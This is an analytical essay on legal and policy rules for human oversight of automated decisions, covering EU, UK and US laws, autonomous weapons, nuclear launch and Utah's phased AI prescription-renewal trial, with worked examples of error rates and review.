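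Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. A company can automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result, and demand that a human intervene.

The GDPR's exception for consent suggests that the rule isn't only meant to prevent errors, since the exception applies regardless of how accurate the system is or how much is at stake. It fits better with the idea that the decision is partly the affected person's business. The GDPR does expect companies to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors, but it doesn't exempt them from the rule if they succeed.

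The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

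For most decisions, this moves human involvement from before the decision to afterwards, and then only if someone complains. Parliament made this large relaxation without requiring any evidence about the systems. A lender whose algorithm wrongly refuses one applicant in ten gained the same freedom as one whose algorithm wrongly refuses one in 1,000.

### American federal agencies and their waivers

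The main federal rule in the United States, memorandum M-25-21, covers only the government's own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. It applies special requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the requirements by adding a reviewer.

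Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their likely impact, monitor their performance, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. As in the EU, testing doesn't replace human oversight.

Unlike the other laws, the memorandum allows waivers for particular systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written assessment of the specific system and its context. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

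An accurate system doesn't automatically qualify, but its record could help. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with a system that gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 500. Its reviewers catch 30% of those errors, or 150, but they also wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions, or 995. Human review then adds a net 845 errors a year. If the errors reviewers introduce do about as much harm as the ones they catch, the officer could reasonably find that requiring review increases the risk. To show this, the agency would have to measure the performance of its reviewers as well as its software, and few laws encourage that.

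The other ground for a waiver does not depend on this kind of evidence. The officer could waive human oversight of even an inaccurate and dangerous system because oversight interferes with something critical. The officer must track waivers, reassess them when conditions change significantly, and report them to the Office of Management and Budget. These duties provide some check on waivers, although the officer works for the agency that wants them.

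### Health decisions for licensed people only

Some American states reserve certain health decisions for licensed professionals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

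SB 1120 seems to leave insurers free to use software to approve treatment. This is a sensible stakes-based rule, because wrongly approving a scan loses the insurer some money, while wrongly refusing one could mean the patient misses the chance to catch a tumour early. The law requires a human decision where *L* is larger for the patient, regardless of how often the software is wrong. It also makes insurers review their software periodically to improve its accuracy, but the software may not refuse care by itself, however accurate it is.

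Requiring a reviewer to hold a licence doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A licensed physician working at that speed adds little beyond a signature. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, which suggests doubt about AI's competence.

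Unqualified people can become licensed, but the Illinois law provides no equivalent route for software. In March 2025, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI*. Among participants with depression who used it, symptoms fell by about half on average. The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations, so it doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe alone. But even with a much larger and better trial, the developer couldn't apply for permission, and the legislature would have to change the law. Neither the Illinois law nor SB 1120 has an expiry date or sets a standard of evidence for lifting its restrictions, whereas Utah can waive some of its rules for a company that wants to test a product.

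### Green's case against oversight laws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do.

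Green thinks these policies do more damage than wasting money on useless reviewers, because they make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. This reassures the public but leaves the flaws in place, and when something goes wrong, people blame the official instead of whoever bought the system.

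In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a defendant's challenge to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by a secret method. The court allowed judges to use such scores at sentencing, with written warnings about their limits, partly because the score wasn't the deciding factor and the judge kept discretion. But nobody had shown that judges could tell when the scores were wrong.

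Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. It couldn't count reviewers as a safeguard without showing that they catch errors. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject it.

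This test is demanding, but less so than proving that an algorithm almost never errs. The agency could insert 100 known errors into the work its reviewers check. If they caught 60, it would know that their catch rate for errors of that kind was probably between 50% and 70%. That might take a few weeks, whereas measuring a very low error probability could take decades.

One objection to Green's test is that it places the burden of proof only on the algorithm. Officials make bad decisions too, but nobody requires an agency to prove that its staff are accurate before they refuse someone a benefit. If approval takes two years, people will suffer two more years of the officials' errors. The test would be fairer if the agency also had to measure how well its officials do without the algorithm.

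His criticism also applies more strongly to some laws than to others. Article 22 of the GDPR no longer covers a decision once a person really makes it, so the protection then depends entirely on how good that person is. Under the AI Act, the developer must still meet the requirements on accuracy, data and risk management when a human oversees the system, so a weak overseer is only one weak safeguard among several.

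### In defence of a fixed rule

A law that applies regardless of a system's accuracy has the same practical advantages as the head of finance's $1 million limit, though it may look crude. A company can tell from Annex III whether its software for ranking job applicants needs oversight, and a regulator can check this without relying on anyone's tests.

An accuracy test would be hard to apply. Suppose the Act exempted hiring software from human oversight if it wrongly rejected fewer than one good applicant in 1,000. By the rule of three, a vendor would need about 3,000 good applicants without a wrongful rejection to show this. But nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so neither the vendor nor the regulator could count the errors. The same problem arises with people refused loans or kept in prison. An exemption based on evidence would also need agreed ways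 of measuring performance. The EU's delay suggests these are hard to settle, since the standards for high-risk systems weren't ready two years after the Act came into force.

Vendors can still game a fixed rule. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification on the intended purpose that the provider specifies. A vendor could say that its ranking tool only "organises" applications while expecting most customers to use it for ranking. But the vendor would have to put that description in writing, and a regulator who saw how customers used the tool could challenge it.

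These arguments support a fixed trigger, but they don't address Green's main complaint, which is about the oversight it requires. A law could decide by use which systems need oversight and still require their operators to measure what reviewers catch, but none of the laws described here clearly requires such measurement.

The table compares the conditions under which each requirement can end. Only M-25-21 lets an official end a requirement for one system based on evidence about that system, and even then the evidence must show that the requirement makes things worse.

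| Law | Trigger | Stated reason | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A listed use, or a role in product safety | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The Commission can delist a use that no longer poses significant risk; nothing for a single accurate system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | The same | None based on accuracy; laws can exempt police and border uses |
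| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision with no real human part in it | The person's rights, freedoms and interests | Consent, a contract or an authorising law |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same, with stricter rules for sensitive data | The same | None based on accuracy; a minister can define "meaningful" involvement |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | Risks to rights and safety, and public trust | A waiver if the requirement adds risk or blocks critical operations |
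| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary | Decisions should fit the individual patient | None |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy and therapeutic decisions | Protection from unqualified providers | None |

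## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. So diplomats, campaigners and AI companies are still arguing about how much human oversight a weapon needs, and they have explained their reasons more openly than most legislators have.

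Human oversight of a weapon can be strict or loose, just as it can for an AI agent that handles invoices. A ship's anti-missile gun may have to fire within seconds, so its crew supervises it instead of approving each shot. Few people object to that, and most of the debate is about weapons that attack people.

### The Red Cross's division

In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*. The paper divided ethical objections to these weapons into those based on the limits of the technology and those that apply whatever it can do.

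An objection based on the limits of technology might be that a drone can't tell a farmer carrying a shovel from a soldier carrying a rifle, or detect that the soldier is trying to surrender. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. If a drone could do this as well as a good soldier, the objection would no longer hold.

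The other objections would remain, because they do not depend on the machine making errors. On this view, it matters how the decision to kill someone is made, as well as whether they are killed. A human should make that decision and be responsible for it, even if a machine would have picked the same target.

The division is useful, but it doesn't account separately for the size of the harm. Suppose 10,000 drones each attack one target, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the wrong one. If their errors are independent, about one attack will be wrong. But the drones probably run the same software, so one fault might affect all of them, for example if they all mistake a new civilian uniform for a military one. If the chance of such a fault is one in 10,000 per mission, the average is still one wrong attack per mission, but the wrong attacks all happen together in a rare massacre.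 Testing drones one at a time would give the same error rate in both cases. A commander can reduce the possible harm by sending fewer drones, limiting where and for how long they may attack, or keeping a way to recall them.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The military already used it for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to let the military use its AI as it saw fit, or lose its contract.

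Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the day before the deadline in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make AI more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

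Those sentences describe a restriction that could end, but they don't specify how reliable the AI would have to be. Someone could reasonably require that it cause no more wrongful deaths than soldiers do, or only a tenth as many, and a weapon might meet the first standard but not the second.

Amodei added that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He gave more reasons the next day, a few hours after Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The table sorts the reasons in the statement and in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

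| What Amodei said | Reason | Would more reliable AI end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is "not reliable enough" | High error probability | Yes |
| AI models have a "basic unpredictability" | Uncertainty about competence | Yes, if tests could show that it had gone |
| A weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side | Error probability and stakes | Mostly, though each error would do as much harm as before |
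| Without oversight, weapons can't be relied on to show a soldier's judgement | Error probability, though he presents it as a further point | Yes, if judgement means choosing well |
| Proper guardrails "don't exist today" | Missing safeguards around the weapon | No, someone would have to build them |
| One person or a few might command 10 million drones | Concentrated power | No |
| Someone has to be able to say no | Accountability and the power to refuse | No |
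| Officers have a right to make decisions about war themselves | Non-error reason | No |

More reliable drones might make the concern about concentrated power more serious, because an army of 10 million drones that often malfunctioned would be of limited use to someone trying to seize a country.

Amodei also told CBS News that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with calling the officers' right to decide a fundamental principle. He may have meant that officers shouldn't hand war over completely, in which case they could decide to attack, set the area and the time limit, and let the drones choose targets within those limits. But he had just described these weapons as firing without any human involvement, and he didn't say how much involvement would satisfy the principle.

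He gave one argument for relaxing the restriction that had nothing to do with reliability or harm: America may need such weapons if its adversaries build them. In the terms of the review rule, waiting for human approval is a greater disadvantage against an enemy who doesn't wait, which raises *c*, the cost of a review. A country might then give up human approval even though its weapons were no less error-prone.

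When the statement came out, a commenter on an online forum noticed a difference between Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and weapons. The restriction on surveillance is a moral one, since Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and more accurate surveillance would presumably be worse. The commenter thought the restriction on weapons seemed to be about timing, and that Anthropic would be happy to supply AI for weapons that kill without human approval once the AI was reliable enough. The commenter worried that some Anthropic employees and some signatories of an open letter about the dispute hadn't realised this and would disagree.

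That worry seems justified. An engineer who thinks Claude makes too many mistakes and another who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill could both support the restriction. They would discover their disagreement when a weapon passed its tests. The commenter's reading seems a little too simple, because Amodei also said in the interview that he wanted an agreement about oversight first. But he described this as a conversation the country needed to have, which isn't a condition anyone could check.

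### The department's position

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department, too, had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The department wanted a contract allowing use for "all lawful purposes".

The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who could change that later. Amodei told CBS News that the department had offered wording that appeared to accept his limits but added phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Parnell answered that the military would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

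This argument is about authority, so it would hold even if Anthropic were right about Claude's reliability. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Amodei partly agreed, saying that a dispute between a company and the Pentagon was no long-term solution and that Congress should set the rules. Still, it doesn't follow that a company must sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe. Amodei said he would have respected a decision to buy from another company, but he objected to the attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing.

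In June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. According to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, many people took the memorandum to be a response to Anthropic, and it makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. Commanders remain responsible however much their systems improve, but the memorandum doesn't require them to approve each strike.

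### Dignity in killing

The best-known objection to autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on how well the technology works is that a machine violates people's dignity by deciding to kill them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought machines might one day follow the laws of war, perhaps better than some soldiers. But he argued that a machine can't understand what it means to end a life, that its victim can't appeal to its humanity, and that it treats the person as an object to process.

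Sparrow developed this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He conceded that the case for letting machines choose targets, at least in some restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit. He still thought that using machines this way failed to respect the enemy's humanity, because even people trying to kill each other owe each other a kind of recognition.

Sparrow acknowledged that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. He thought this was still enough to justify a ban. But conventions change, so this kind of dignity objection could weaken over a generation or two, even though test results are irrelevant to it.

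Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow that using accepted weapons shows no more respect for people than using autonomous ones. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference ten miles away without knowing who is there, and the shell cannot recognise the humanity of the people it hits. They also argued that if a robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, respect for those civilians could be a reason to send the robot.

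It is hard to defend rejecting autonomous weapons for the sake of their targets' dignity if the weapons would kill fewer civilians. Suppose that out of 1,000 strikes, human operators would wrongly kill 40 civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill ten. Someone who rejects the weapon on grounds of dignity is accepting 30 more civilian deaths, and most of those civilians would surely have preferred to live. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the laws of war already restrict how soldiers may fight, as well as how many people they may kill. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even though killing a soldier is legal and arguably worse than blinding him.

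Amanda Sharkey, who has serious concerns about autonomous weapons, concluded in a 2019 article that they can violate dignity in several ways but aren't unique in this. Dignity is also an ambiguous concept. She advised opponents to raise other objections besides dignity, including the weapons' difficulty in following the law and their effect on how easily countries go to war. This is probably good advice for winning the argument, but a coalition with several reasons will find it harder to agree on when to stop campaigning.

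Simpson and Müller, who responded to Sparrow's argument about responsibility, think the important issue is how a weapon redistributes risk. Sending robots instead of soldiers protects the soldiers, but it would be unfair if civilians bore more risk as a result. Simpson and Müller argue that some autonomous weapons could distribute risk fairly, which would make them permissible in principle, and that governments should regulate how companies design and build them.

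Other writers hold that the burden of proof is on people who want a ban, and that they haven't met it. Nobody knows how to measure a violation of dignity, so either side would struggle to meet that burden. If a country may use a new weapon until somebody shows that it is wrong, campaigners have to prove that it violates dignity. If the country must first show that the weapon is acceptable, its generals have to prove that it doesn't. The burden of proof about errors is easier to assign to the country building the weapon, since the civilians near its targets have no way to test it.

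### What the American public objects to

If concern about dignity were the main reason people oppose autonomous weapons, making the weapons more accurate would hardly change their opposition. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a *Security Studies* survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. They examined the concerns that the technology is prone to accidents, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that automated killing is undignified.

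Opposition to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed that these weapons make more errors than weapons with human operators. There was limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose them. Much of the opposition might therefore disappear if autonomous weapons proved more accurate.

This differs from the German experiment in which people preferred human experts in serious matters even after learning that the algorithm succeeded more often. One possible explanation is that respondents picture a different human alternative in each case, and may trust a radiologist more than a frightened 20-year-old with a rifle. The survey also asked citizens of a country that would probably use these weapons. People who live where the weapons would be used might care more about dignity, or even more about errors.

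### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that no other country had published such a detailed policy when the directive first came out.

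According to GovCon Wire, the Pentagon described the directive's purpose as preventing unintended engagements by mitigating potential failures. The directive aims to minimise both the probability of such failures (*p*) and their consequences (*L*), and it separates the two more clearly than most laws do. An unintended engagement is an attack the commander didn't want, so this rationale doesn't apply when the commander wanted the attack and the weapon hit the right person. It therefore offers little help to someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity.

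According to Lawfare, the directive sets out which weapons need an extra review before development. It doesn't ban any, though many people think it does. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, which a spokesperson told in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require the review, or every such proposal had received a waiver. Like one of the waivers for American civilian agencies, this one depends on how much the system is needed, not on evidence that it works.

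The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. The vagueness makes the rule adaptable, but it also lets officials relax the rule without changing its wording. If they decided that a better weapon needed less supervision, outsiders could not easily tell whether the reason was test results or a shortage of operators.

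Tan gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a person has made a decision. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier and a commander has approved as a target. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan says it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. If they do, the commander has approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and the drones decide which vehicles were part of it. Better recognition software would reduce mistakes in identifying the tanks, but it wouldn't settle whether the earlier approval still counted.

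The June memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, because AI's capabilities are changing quickly. The Pentagon was still working on the update in July. An annual review gives officials a regular occasion to check whether the evidence has changed, which most laws on civilian AI don't provide. But the memorandum includes no criteria for deciding what evidence would justify more or less autonomy.

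Congress may make parts of the directive harder to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing reviews into law and require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

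The bill also requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the cut goes through, the office will have fewer people to test more complicated weapons, and the military will take longer to learn which ones it can trust.

### The Geneva agreement

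On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028. The governments postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. They belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most members want. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries that opposed negotiating binding rules.

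Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while most governments taking part answered that it was written without automated targeting in mind. This dispute reflects a disagreement about what the law is for. The existing rules mainly concern whether an attack hits a military target and how much it harms nearby civilians. A machine that met those requirements as reliably as a good officer would seem to comply. People who want "meaningful human control", the phrase used by the Red Cross, often think that a person has to make the judgement the law requires, however good a machine's judgement is.

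The Red Cross's proposals use both kinds of reason. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and separately to ban those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits, for example on where and for how long they operate. A developer could avoid the first ban by making its weapon predictable, but a weapon that targets people would still be banned even if it never hit the wrong person.

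A treaty that combined both bans could usefully say which of them depends on the state of the technology. Changing a treaty by consensus is slow, so a limit that suited the weapons of 2028 might stay in force for decades after the reason for it had gone. But if governments justify every limit by pointing to today's errors, a country with a more accurate weapon will have a good argument for ignoring all the limits, including those that other countries meant to be permanent. A non-binding text would avoid holding countries to outdated limits, but it would also let any government drop human control whenever it liked, even without evidence.

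### Nuclear launch

The Senate's draft bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and no test result would lift the ban. Software that might start a nuclear war would therefore face a stricter rule than a drone that might kill the wrong 20 people, which needs a review and realistic trials.

Governments had made similar commitments before. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human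 actions. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it.

Few of these texts explain why humans should keep control. Biden and Xi gave no reason, perhaps because it seemed obvious, or because two rival governments could agree on a conclusion more easily than on an argument for it. The policy Congress adopted mentions the integrity of safeguards, which concerns errors and interference, and the president's decisions, which concern authority. The UN resolution is more explicit, warning that AI could distort decisions and leave people less time to make them.

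None of the texts includes a condition for ending its commitment based on how well AI performs. But most of the commitments are politically fragile. Biden and Xi's statement isn't a treaty, so a later president could quickly abandon it. Congress can repeal its own policy, and the General Assembly's resolution isn't binding.

There is a good case for ignoring test results here, based on both the stakes and the probability of error. Suppose a warning system never misses a real missile attack and raises a false alarm only once in ten years, or on about one day in 3,650. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. If the system launched missiles whenever it raised an alarm, about 99% of its launches would be mistaken. If false alarms were 100 times rarer, any given alarm would still be as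 likely to be false as real. By the rule of three, showing that the system raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 years would require 3,000 years of observation without a false alarm.

Those figures are invented, but every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report mistaken, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov used information that wasn't built into the system, though a modern system could include it. A different officer might have reported the alarm as real.

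Some strategists think that requiring human approval could become dangerous. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that newer missiles might leave an American president too little time to respond, and suggested an automated system that could respond in time. They worried that an enemy who expected no response would be more likely to attack. Their argument assumes that a response has to be quick. But the United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so it could retaliate hours or days later. Waiting for a person to check an alarm therefore does relatively little to weaken its ability to retaliate, as long as the submarines stay hidden and someone with authority survives to give the order. A country with only a few missiles in known places would lose more by waiting.

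Even if a warning system always detected incoming missiles correctly, someone would still have to decide whether to kill millions of people in reply. Auditors couldn't check that decision against a correct answer, and most people would presumably want someone they elected to make it. This reason for human oversight doesn't depend on the system making errors, and unlike the argument from the dignity of a single soldier on a battlefield, it gets stronger as more lives are at stake.

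Human control of the launch decision doesn't guarantee a careful decision. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, although the crews who handle the weapons must work in pairs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee's draft has no such ban. Under the draft, AI could interpret the satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and prepare a list of targets before the president gave an order. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little chance of noticing a mistake in any of this work.

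## Cases in which oversight was reduced in steps

Some civilian regulators have approved schedules for removing human checks in steps as evidence about a system builds up. One of the most detailed schedules is from a trial in Utah, where an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Physicians start by checking every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and by the end of the schedule they check only a small sample afterwards. In contrast, almost none of the rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch specify what evidence would justify relaxing them.

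### Utah's three phases

State laws generally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. But since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive a rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The state uses trials under these waivers to learn whether the rule needs changing. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025, and a trial of AI prescription renewals began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

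A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up her current prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new medicine or change a dose, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

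The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the schedule.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

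Published accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

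The state later changed the first of these numbers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

Requiring 250 prescriptions for each drug group was a real improvement. The agreement covered about 190 drugs, so the original 250 patients averaged little more than one per drug. The system could have left phase one even if 200 of the renewals had been for blood pressure tablets and only two for blood thinners. If there are nine groups, Doctronic now needs 2,250 prescriptions. Even so, the list includes more than 30 cardiovascular drugs, and 250 prescriptions spread evenly over those would be about seven or eight each.

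### What 250 cases can show

By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1.2%. At that rate, the system would get about 120 of its next 10,000 renewals wrong, which might be tolerable for allergy tablets but not for blood thinners. If the physicians catch only 60% of errors, the bound rises to 2%. If they catch every error, another 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower the bound to 0.24%, though by then the patients would already have received their renewals.

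The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Officials know how many cases to wait for, but they have to decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

### The first five months

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the rest to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

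The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. If second physicians had reviewed every renewal and also questioned 9%, that 9% would have included the 3% that both questioned and another 6% that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85% of the renewals. The approval rate for the same recommendations is therefore 85% if both physicians must approve, 91% if only the first physician's approval counts, and 97% if approval from either is enough.

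Whether a system advances could depend on whether approval from either physician counts as agreement. Utah requires at least 95% agreement in its newer trials of AI that starts treatments. Doctronic's trial doesn't have to meet that standard, but it would pass if either physician's approval were enough and fail otherwise.

When a physician disagrees with the AI, the AI may be wrong, but the physician may also be too cautious, or both choices may be reasonable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the disputed cases as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

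So the bound of 1.2% might apply to serious harm, if 250 cases pass without any, but not to ordinary mistakes. If the 3% of renewals that neither physician approved were all errors, there would be seven or eight errors in 250 cases, and the upper bound on the error rate would be above 5%.

Physicians who agree with the AI can be wrong for the same reason it is, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that the pharmacy database records which medicines a patient has collected, but lacks the blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital notes in a full medical record. If a patient doesn't mention that she has developed kidney disease, the AI and both physicians may approve the same dangerous renewal. Reviewing more cases in this way wouldn't reveal the problem.

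The office considered allowing renewals only for patients who shared their medical records or had a free video appointment. It recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients refuse. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring records or an appointment might have shut out many of the people the trial was meant to help. The office also noted that clinicians already approve many renewals with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. That is a fair argument about what to compare the AI with, but as the office acknowledged, a pharmacist may know the patient, and medical records matter most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic's patients have.

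Doctronic's own physicians supplied the five-month data, so people working for the company judged a product that the company wants the state to approve. The law professor Michelle Mello had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

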